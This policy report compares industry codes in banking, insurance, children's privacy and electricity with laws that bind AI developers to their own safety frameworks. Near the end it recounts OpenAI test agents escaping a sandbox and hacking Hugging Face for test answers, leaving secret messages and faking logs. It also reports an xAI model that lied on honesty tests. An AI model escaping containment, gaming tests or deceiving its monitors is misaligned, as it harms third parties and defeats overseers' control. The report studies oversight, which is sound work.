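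The association also wanted to remove clauses it thought repeated the law. The most important was a promise to lend with the care and skill of a "diligent and prudent banker". One reason was liability, because repeating a legal duty in the code also makes it a term of the customer's contract. The association said the complaints authority, when consulted, had not identified a decision about this kind of loan that depended on the clause alone. Consumer groups opposed the removal, and the banks restored the clause after ASIC's consultation. ASIC approved the code in June 2024 with the clause included but without any enforceable provisions.

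ASIC could stop the banks from removing a promise because it could withhold its approval, which they valued, but it could not set a penalty for breaking one.

The association left some promises out of the code and keeps them in separate guidelines on subjects such as family violence, financial abuse and the sale of debts. It told ASIC that it had not drafted these guidelines with the certainty a contract needs, and that some of their aims were aspirational. Flexible guidance is useful when banks are trying out new methods, but customers can't sue over it. Anthropic similarly separates its public goals from its legal compliance framework.

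The association also argued that a recommendation describing what banks already did should not require a change to the code. It made a similar argument when Callaghan wanted banks to identify customers who qualified for low-fee accounts, saying that banks already had to contact these customers under a separate arrangement with the competition regulator. When ASIC examined four banks, it found that most of their efforts had moved only 0.5% to 3% of eligible customers to cheaper accounts.

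Australia's mutual banks and credit unions have their own code, which ASIC has never approved. In *Independent Review 2025–26 Customer Owned Banking Code of Practice Final Report*, Scheerlinck (2026) worried that seeking approval might lead these banks to promise less, in case ASIC later wanted to make their promises enforceable. ASIC told her it can approve a code that has no enforceable provisions, but she still thought the risk was worth watching. She recommended waiting until the next review, although the code's compliance committee, the complaints authority and consumer groups all wanted the banks to apply now.

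Scheerlinck found a more immediate problem in the compliance committee's funding. The banks' association had more than once approved less than the committee said it needed, which limited its investigations and public reports. A stronger text would not help customers much if the committee could not check whether banks followed it.

### The insurance code becomes a contract

General insurers are making a change closer to the one at issue, and their critics say the text of their code is getting weaker. In June 2026 the insurers published a new draft, which they intend to make enforceable through each customer's insurance contract instead of through penalty-backed provisions. The Insurance Council of Australia's *Insurance industry opens consultation on new code of practice* (2026) promised "a significant uplift in protections".

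The committee that oversees the current code disagreed. It welcomed the new contractual rights and some new commitments, such as higher standards for experts' reports, but said the draft would be a step back overall, according to the trade press report *Updated code may fail ASIC test, industry told*. It was particularly concerned about its own powers to investigate. Financial Counselling Victoria said insurers had often replaced mandatory duties with broader principles or discretionary wording. Consumer Action Law Centre (2026) added that the draft gave insurers more reasons to delay decisions on claims and weakened earlier commitments on how they investigate claims.

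Customers would not be able to enforce the principles under the contract. If the critics are right, insurers have moved some promises out of the part that customers could enforce. This would fit the argument that liability weakens promises, but consumer groups have a reason to emphasise losses and insurers have a reason to emphasise gains. The draft could also change before insurers sent a final version to ASIC, which they planned to do in late October.

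Under ASIC's guidance, a code that replaces an approved one should not leave consumers worse off overall. ASIC has never approved the insurance code, so that rule would not protect the code's existing promises. ASIC could still refuse to approve the new code on other grounds.

### Safe harbours for children's websites

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 restricts how online services collect personal information from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Congress also let industry groups run their own compliance programmes, with the FTC's approval, and gave a safe harbour to companies that follow them. A member company deals first with its programme and is less likely to face the FTC directly.

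The FTC approves a programme only if it protects children at least as well as the FTC's own rules, requires independent checks on its members, and gives them effective incentives to comply. This minimum standard leaves little room to weaken a programme's rules. When the video game industry's programme proposed changes in 2018, two advocacy groups objected that some would reduce children's privacy, and the FTC made the programme amend them.

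The minimum also became the usual standard. In a 2019 filing, Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood and other advocacy groups reported that most programmes copied the FTC's wording or came close to it. They also found little sign that industry had updated its rules faster than government. Only one programme had amended its rules since 2014, apart from another that did so for other reasons.

Few companies joined the programmes. In 2019 an executive at one of them estimated that all seven covered probably less than 10% of the market. The FTC had brought only 31 cases in 20 years, so a company that didn't join was unlikely to face one, and protection from FTC enforcement had little value.

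There is no reliable public count of how often programmes disciplined their members. Each programme must report its disciplinary actions to the FTC every year. By 2019 the FTC had six years of these reports, but it had released only edited copies for 2014 and 2015 and withheld most of the contents. In 2020 an FTC commissioner suggested publishing complaints and disciplinary actions, according to National Law Review's *Addressing Possible Limits of COPPA Safe Harbors*. In 2025 the FTC tightened the programmes' reporting duties and made them publish lists of their members, but parents still can't see how strictly a programme treats its members.

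A study published in 2018 found that children's apps belonging to a programme were about as likely as others to send out, without a parent's consent, information that identified a child's device. The researchers tested 5,855 popular children's apps for Android phones and found 257 that belonged to a programme. They tested only free apps, but many children use those.

### When the programmes failed

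TRUSTe, which ran one of the programmes, had promised to recheck every year all the companies that displayed its privacy seals. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013, though the FTC did not say how many involved children's sites. TRUSTe settled and agreed to keep detailed records. New York's attorney general later found that TRUSTe had failed to stop illegal tracking on children's websites it had certified, including Roblox.com and Hasbro.com. TRUSTe remained on the FTC's approved list.

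In 2021 the FTC removed a programme from the list for the first time. It had approved Aristotle International in 2012, but early in 2021 its staff warned Aristotle that it was not monitoring members properly (Millar and Marshall, 2021). Aristotle withdrew on 1 June, and the FTC announced its removal on 4 August. The removal had little effect on Aristotle because it had already left, but its members lost their favourable treatment.

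The FTC said there was a clear conflict of interest when the companies under review paid for the programme reviewing them. In an earlier report to Congress, it had called the safe harbour a cost-effective way to promote compliance. Both can be true, because letting someone else do the checking costs the government little, but a programme that disciplines its members may lose their fees.

### Why the grid rules worked better

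| | US power grid | Australian banking code | US children's privacy programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's power over the text | FERC can refuse a standard or order specific changes | ASIC can refuse approval but can't impose an enforceable clause | The FTC can refuse rules weaker than its own |
| Who checks companies | Regional bodies, with further checks by NERC and FERC | A compliance committee separate from the banks | Programmes that members pay for |
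| Penalty for breaking the industry's rules | More than US$1.5 million per violation per day at most | Compensation or the committee's sanctions, but no civil penalty | The programme's own discipline, unless the FTC steps in |
| Event that created demand for enforcement | The 2003 blackout | Misconduct that the royal commission exposed | None comparable |

The electricity industry also pays for its own oversight, because NERC and the regional bodies get most of their money from charges that power companies collect from electricity users. But FERC approves their budgets, and a utility that dislikes an audit can't leave NERC. Members of the children's programmes could leave, and FTC staff had to catch the programmes' failures from outside.

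The wording of the rules depended less on penalties than on the regulator's power to change it. In both the grid and banking cases, companies facing legal liability preferred wording that gave them more discretion. FERC could order the industry to remove such wording. ASIC could bargain over the text, but it needed the banks' consent before a penalty could apply.

Public anger alone does not explain the difference, because banking had a scandal large enough to produce a royal commission and a new law. The grid also had a disaster whose cause investigators could trace to particular companies and broken rules. They published the evidence within eight months, and the case for penalties was easy to make. When an app quietly passes on a child's identifier, there is no comparable visible event, and the child and parents may never find out.

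## Laws that already hold AI developers to their own frameworks

Since January 2026, California has been able to penalise an AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. No American regulator can order a developer to tighten its framework, as the US energy regulator, FERC, can with rules written by electricity companies. The European Union has a general law, the AI Act, and a code of practice that requires each company that signs it to write and follow a framework.

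California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois's is Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the framework? | The company | The company | The company | The company, following detailed instructions in the code |
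| Can an authority refuse it? | No | No | No | No, but the EU's AI Office can act if the company's safety measures fall short of the AI Act |
| Is departing from it a breach in itself? | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the company must implement it | No, the breach would be of the AI Act |
| Can the company amend it? | Yes, if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, and it must update it every year | Yes, if it sends the AI Office the new text and a list of changes |
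| Who audits compliance? | Nobody | Nobody | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Nobody routinely, but the AI Office can investigate |

### What the American laws require

SB 53 places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and that had revenue above US$500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the Act, they must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It has to cover ten subjects, including:

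- the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous;
- the safeguards that follow;
- the use of outside testers;
- the security of model weights;
- the risks when the company uses a model internally.

The Act only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. A company that never used outside testers could perhaps comply by explaining that it preferred to do its own testing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of the bill, called this "a very light-touch approach". The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, is slightly firmer because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects. A one-line answer would probably not be enough there, but New York sets no minimum level of safety either.

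Both laws also ban a large developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about its implementation of, or compliance with" its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that skips a promised test has committed one breach. If it then publishes a report claiming to have done the test, it has committed another, which may be easier to prove because the false claim is in writing.

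Whenever a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarizing the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and the role outsiders played in them.

The laws also limit which promises they cover, because they define a framework as dealing with "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than US$1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control. A promise about anything else may not be enforceable, even if it appears in the same document.

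The 10^26 threshold has a similar effect. A developer that trains an equally dangerous model below the threshold falls outside the law. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the definitions need updating.

### How these laws differ from a registered code

An Australian phone company has to follow a code that its trade association negotiated and ACMA accepted, but an AI developer in California follows a framework it wrote itself, so two competitors can have quite different obligations to the public. Nobody has to approve either framework, whereas under Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation an agency could send back a weak one.

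California's enforcement is stronger than that under the Australian codes, at least on paper. The state's Attorney General can go to court over the first breach, because a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" is immediately liable for a penalty.

But a developer can also change the text on its own. SB 53 gives it 30 days after a "material modification" to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose a developer has promised in its framework to allow six weeks of outside testing before each release, and a rival is about to launch a better model. The developer could delete the promise on Monday, release its own model on Tuesday and publish the new framework nearly a month later. SB 53 does not clearly forbid this. A court might decide that the company was still bound by the version on its website, but no court has considered the question.

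The duty to give reasons still improves on the voluntary period, when, by Zhu's count, developers usually left outsiders to notice that they had weakened a commitment. The Attorney General cannot reject a reason for being poor, but a misleading reason could be a breach.

### Who checks

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required an outside audit every year. SB 53 dropped that requirement. The state instead relies on what companies publish, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports from employees. Staff who work on safety can report a breach to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish them for it. The company must also give them an anonymous way to report problems internally and send them monthly updates on any investigation.

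New York will have a specialist office inside its Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers it oversees. Large developers must register by filing a disclosure statement, and the office can fine them US$1,000 a day if they don't. It can also make rules, including ones that require companies to report or publish more. Of the three states, New York comes closest to giving a regulator influence over what frameworks contain, but the Act does not let the office reject a framework.

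Illinois is the only one of the three to require audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes the bill's rules on what auditors can see and must publish, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the first audits to 2028. Auditors will be able to find broken promises that outsiders would have missed. But they will check each company against its own framework, so one with a vague framework will find it easier to pass.

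### What a breach can cost

In California the maximum penalty is US$1 million per violation. In New York it is US$1 million for a first violation and US$3 million for each later one. New York's legislature originally passed maximums of US$10 million and US$30 million, but a 2026 amendment cut them by 90% before the law took effect, bringing them closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

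For the smallest company that California's law covers, the maximum is a tiny share of a year's revenue:

US$1 million ÷ US$500 million = 0.2%

The leading developers earn many times more than that, so the share is even smaller for them. They would probably worry more about bad publicity, or evidence for a larger lawsuit, than about the fine.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the maximum for a company that supplies general-purpose AI models is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be:

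3% × €20 billion = €600 million

### The European code

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, and a code of practice provides the rest.

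The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, rather than industry, to draft the code. More than 1,000 participants commented, including AI companies, academics and campaign groups. The Commission published the final version in July 2025, about two months after the deadline in the Act. If the experts had not finished the code, or if it had been inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself. eSafety has a similar power to write a standard, but in the EU the experts, not the companies that had to follow the code, would have lost control of the text.

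Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it is meeting its duties under the Act, and the Commission can take its commitments into account when setting a fine. However, following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, and can expect more questions.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign. Meta refused in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitments on frameworks, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

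Under that chapter, a company must write and implement a "state-of-the-art" framework. It has to define levels of risk, explain which risks it considers acceptable, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days of finalising the framework. It has to publish only a summary, and only as far as this helps to assess or reduce the risks, whereas American companies publish their frameworks but can redact trade secrets. The company must also have outside evaluators test its models, unless a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

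Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act against these companies. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask a company to reduce a risk. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can fine companies that break the Act, give misleading answers or refuse access to a model.

A company that ignores its framework therefore doesn't automatically break European law, though it would break California's. The Commission has to show that the company failed one of its duties under the Act, and the broken framework would be strong evidence of that. The advantage is that a company can't protect itself with a weak framework, because the Act's duties apply whatever it promised.

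### The first complaint under SB 53

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's voluntary safety framework since 2023.

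For models at that level, the framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with the model. Based on its tests and the judgment of its internal safety advisers, OpenAI had concluded that the model lacked this autonomy, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working alone, and that OpenAI should have clarified the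 rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, had read the documents and did not think they were ambiguous.

OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether its own model fell under it. ACMA considers whether a code's wording is enforceable before accepting it, but SB 53 does not require anyone to check a framework's wording this way. In contract disputes, courts often read ambiguous wording against whoever wrote it. A California court could read a framework the same way, which would give developers a reason to write clearly.

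The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no outcome has become public in the ten months since. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which can choose and change their own plans as long as they follow them and are honest about them.

### OpenAI's framework before and after SB 53

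In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. It also kept using its Preparedness Framework, which it last revised substantially in April 2025. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the new framework's main terms.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
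|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | "High" and "critical" | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| What follows from a level | Safeguards for each level | Mitigations for each tier |
| Results for models released from June to September 2026 | Published | No tiers published |

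The new document added categories for loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks into a main category, whereas the older framework had listed them as subjects for further research. Self-improvement no longer has its own category, but OpenAI didn't withdraw its commitment on it, because the older framework still applies.

On paper, then, OpenAI promised more in the document that carries penalties, which is the opposite of what we would expect if liability makes companies promise less. The manipulation category is notable because OpenAI had dropped the closely related risk of persuasion from its main categories in April 2025.

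SB 53 probably didn't prompt these additions, since its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation. The European code does, and its safety chapter names the same four risks as OpenAI's new document. OpenAI more likely wrote one document for both sets of rules and took its categories from the stricter one. If so, the comparison is evidence that companies can end up promising more when a regulator lists the subjects they must cover, but it shows little about the effect of SB 53's penalties.

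KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. Anthropic made its change a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, but attributed it to competition.

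### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not followed the new document either. OpenAI had promised to give each new model a tier for each of the four risks. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini found no tiers in the published safety reports for any of them.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had published evaluations of the models under its Preparedness Framework, in which it rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. It called that framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

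This complaint looks stronger than the February one, because there is less wording to argue about. If OpenAI did not assign the tiers, it did not follow its framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it probably broke the separate duty to publish a summary of its assessments and their results. OpenAI's best defence is that its published evaluations covered the same risks under different names. That defence could work for cyber offence and biological weapons, but it is harder to make for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project.

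SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. If a court counted one for each release, the maximum would be US$3 million. If it counted every missing tier, it would be:

3 releases × 4 risks × US$1 million = US$12 million

The real figure could be lower still, since penalties depend on severity and the manipulation tier may fall outside the law.

### An attack that nobody had to report

The largest known failure of control at an AI developer did not trigger SB 53's reporting rule. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The test was supposed to run in a closed environment without internet access. Agents running on the models found a flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the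 attack itself, and OpenAI learned only afterwards that its own agents were responsible.

Developers in California must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to model weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
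- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Nobody died in the attack. A state official told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED explained that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

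The exclusion is arguably narrower than that, because it covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. Mission Local reported that, according to the research nonprofit METR, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks much like deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring. The state could still reply that the attack did not show a materially greater risk of a catastrophe, which the law sets at more than 50 casualties or US$1 billion of damage. The law leaves room for judgement here, and California's officials chose the interpretation that required the least from the company.

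New York's law will give developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, but it uses the same four definitions, so a similar attack in 2027 could go unreported there too.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI let them examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour as early as May. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. An Illinois auditor would have to check whether OpenAI had followed its framework, the kind of question OpenAI kept out of this investigation.

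Nobody outside the state government knows how many incidents companies have reported. Companies report incidents through a confidential channel, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. The first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

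OpenAI then asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed the law before it passed, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### California sues under older laws

Attorneys general from 15 other states, none of which had its own frontier AI law, reacted before California did. In an August letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop tests that prompted its models to carry out advanced attacks. They said the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws.

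California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

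Two of the complaint's allegations are that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and that it misled the public about its safeguards. Both closely match conduct that SB 53 prohibits, but the complaint's first page lists California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law instead. SB 53 may still come up, because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute.

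The choice makes sense given what the state wants. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state is seeking money and an order to stop the risky activities. SB 53's penalties are small, and its penalty section does not mention court orders to change how a company works. Under the older laws, the state also doesn't have to find a promise that OpenAI broke, as it would to prove a breach of a framework. To prove a public nuisance, it has to show that the company's conduct harmed or endangered the public.

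OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it had cooperated with Attorney General Rob Bonta. The court has not yet ruled on any of this. In September, Bonta had said his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

Congress could also cut the record short, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In November 2026, a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was before Congress but had not passed.

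## What the record implies for AI developers' frameworks

Most legislatures have yet to choose a design for frontier AI laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of a consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks and follow them. That consensus doesn't settle whether an authority can refuse a framework, which rule applies in the meantime, whether a first breach carries a penalty, who can weaken a promise, or how anyone would discover a broken one. Experience with phone companies, online services, banks and electricity companies provides evidence on these choices.

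### One broken promise under four kinds of rule

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help until it has a filter that stops people from using the model for hacking. After a rival launches a better product, the developer releases such a model without the filter.

| Kind of rule | When liability arises | Who could find the breach | How the developer could have drafted its way out |
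|---|---|---|---|
| Registered code, two-step route | When the developer disobeys a direction, so perhaps never | The regulator, rivals and users | By negotiating softer words with the rest of the industry, if the regulator accepts them |
| Industry standard | On 1 March | The regulator, rivals and users | It could only lobby, because the regulator writes the text |
| Law binding the company to its own framework | On 1 March, if the promise is still in the framework | Staff, watchdogs who read its reports, and in Illinois an auditor | By writing a vague promise, or deleting a clear one before release |
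| Statutory duty of care | On 1 March, if releasing without the filter was unreasonable | The regulator, and people the model harmed | It can't escape the duty, but a vague promise leaves less evidence against it |

Under the two-step route, suppose the regulator issues a direction on 1 May with 14 days to comply, about as fast as eSafety acted against the nudify service. If the developer switches the filter on by 14 May, it pays nothing for the 74 days without it. If it had also let people download the model, they could still run their own copies without the filter.

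Under a duty of care, the regulator would have to persuade a court that the release was unreasonable. The promise would be strong evidence, since the developer had said that such a model needed a filter. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that courts in negligence cases ask what reasonable companies do, not merely what companies commonly do, so even voluntary guidance can carry legal weight. Deleting the promise would therefore help the developer less than it would under California's SB 53, because a court could look at what competitors had promised. A negligence claim normally has to wait until someone is hurt, but a statutory duty can apply as soon as a company fails to take a reasonable step.

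Under all four rules, the developer also runs the tests that decide whether its model has reached the danger level, so it can avoid the requirements by concluding that the model falls short. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first framework, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

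Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, also describes two cases at other companies. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Google had promised new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model covered the update, and later said that it had done additional ones.

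A rule could close part of this gap by assuming that a model has reached the danger level unless the developer can show otherwise. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as highly capable at hacking because it could not rule that out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers were in the same position in 2025. Reversing the burden of proof would make safeguards compulsory for some models that don't need them, which is reasonable when the safeguard is a filter but much harder to justify when it is a pause.

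### Power to refuse a framework

The record is clearest on whether regulators should be able to require changes to a code. eSafety and the US energy regulator could send weak wording back, and the industries improved it. Australia's financial regulator could not attach a penalty to a clause without the banks' consent, and never got it. Companies that face liability will usually keep wording that gives them leeway unless someone can make them change it.

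In the example, the developer's lawyers would want to replace "will not release until" with "will consider appropriate safeguards before release", and SB 53 would let them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compared several ways of governing AI and judged that the labs' voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design. The labs define safety, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results. SB 53 adds a penalty but otherwise leaves this arrangement in place.

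The main practical objection is that approval would be too slow. Anthropic published four versions of its framework between February and May 2026, while eSafety took 14 months to accept its first codes. An authority could avoid this delay by letting each framework take effect immediately and ordering changes to individual clauses later, as the energy regulator did with 56 grid standards in 2007. There are only about a dozen developers, so the authority could read every version.

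Official approval of a framework should not protect its developer from lawsuits, however. If it did, any loophole that officials missed would become a legal defence.

### A default rule

Refusing a weak code does little good if nothing replaces it. eSafety's refusal of two codes left a gap of almost 19 months, and phone customers are still covered by the weak 2019 code. Neither delay did the companies much harm.

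An AI law could put a default rule in force before developers submit their first frameworks. For example, until an authority accepted a developer's own commitments, the rule could bar that developer from releasing a model above a stated danger level without outside confirmation that its safeguards work. A developer that released such a model without confirmation while still negotiating would break the rule, so it would gain nothing by prolonging the talks. The authority would need a deadline for responding, because it could otherwise block a company by never answering.

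A good default is hard to write while nobody agrees on the best safeguards. But the default only has to be tolerable, because any company that dislikes it can propose something better. The European code of practice and the strongest company frameworks already contain usable text.

The alternative is usually to write the rule after a disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of the United States, which began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception. Its leaders campaigned for the 1926 federal law that introduced some certification, because they thought air travel could not reach its full commercial potential without it. The government still raised the standards a great deal after later crashes.

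### Penalties for a first breach

A phone company can correct a late bill, so a regulator loses little by warning it first. A developer may not be able to undo the release of a dangerous model, so the two-step route is a particularly poor choice for AI. SB 53 allows a penalty for the first breach, but the maximum of US$1 million is too small. Early in 2026, Anthropic's revenue was approaching US$20 billion a year, according to Gallagher, or about US$1 million every 26 minutes.

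Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing on 1 March instead of waiting earned the developer US$30 million, and that it had a 25% chance of being caught and penalised. To remove the temptation, the penalty would have to exceed:

US$30 million ÷ 25% = US$120 million

If a court counted the release as one violation, SB 53's maximum would be less than a hundredth of that. The American grid rules allow more than US$1.5 million per violation per day, so the same breach could cost about:

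74 days × US$1.5 million = US$111 million

A daily penalty also gives the developer a reason to add the filter quickly. But large penalties on their own would lead companies to promise less, so a legislature that raises them should also let an authority reject vague wording.

An enforcer that can punish a first breach doesn't have to. The grid's enforcers seldom fine a company for a minor breach that it fixes. A developer that reports a faulty filter the day it finds the fault deserves different treatment from one that knowingly released a model with no filter.

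### Who may lower a commitment

Australia's phone companies could not weaken their code without ACMA's agreement. An AI developer in the United States can weaken its framework by itself.

SB 53 requires the developer to publish a justification, but Zhu found that this has not yet made weaker promises easier to spot. Developers left 60% of material changes unidentified in the three revisions completed before the law took effect, and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. When Google DeepMind revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, it dropped the example of a doubling in pace and announced that it had "sharpened" its danger levels. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of most of its revisions, but not of its largest, version 3.0. When it described that revision, it did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes.

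Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little effort, because marked-up copies would supply most of the list. But the requirement would not be enough in the example, because the developer could still delete its promise the day before the release and publish an accurate list weeks later.

A notice period would prevent this. If weaker promises took effect 90 days after publication and stronger ones took effect immediately, a developer could still relax its commitments, but not in the week a rival launched. An authority could waive the wait for dropping a safeguard that had turned out not to work.

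Some flexibility is worth protecting. Stelling and colleagues note that a framework can help a company learn how to manage new risks or give outsiders something to hold the company to. Cautious, changeable language suits only the first use. A company could reasonably keep a separate document for each purpose, as Anthropic does. But Gallagher warns that Anthropic's legal document sets out levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it. Keeping two documents is a good solution only if an authority can reject the legal one for requiring too little.

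### How anyone would find out

ACMA had an ombudsman who received tens of thousands of complaints a year, and eSafety could test Roblox for itself. California has neither advantage. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, says enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Late amendments also narrowed the group of employees the law protects, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

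In the example, outsiders might notice the missing filter by trying to misuse the model, but they couldn't do this if the developer used the model only internally. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted two critics who thought that an OpenAI model in internal use had reached "critical", the top level for hacking in the company's framework. That level requires safeguards before development can continue. The critics had to rely on what became public about the model after OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

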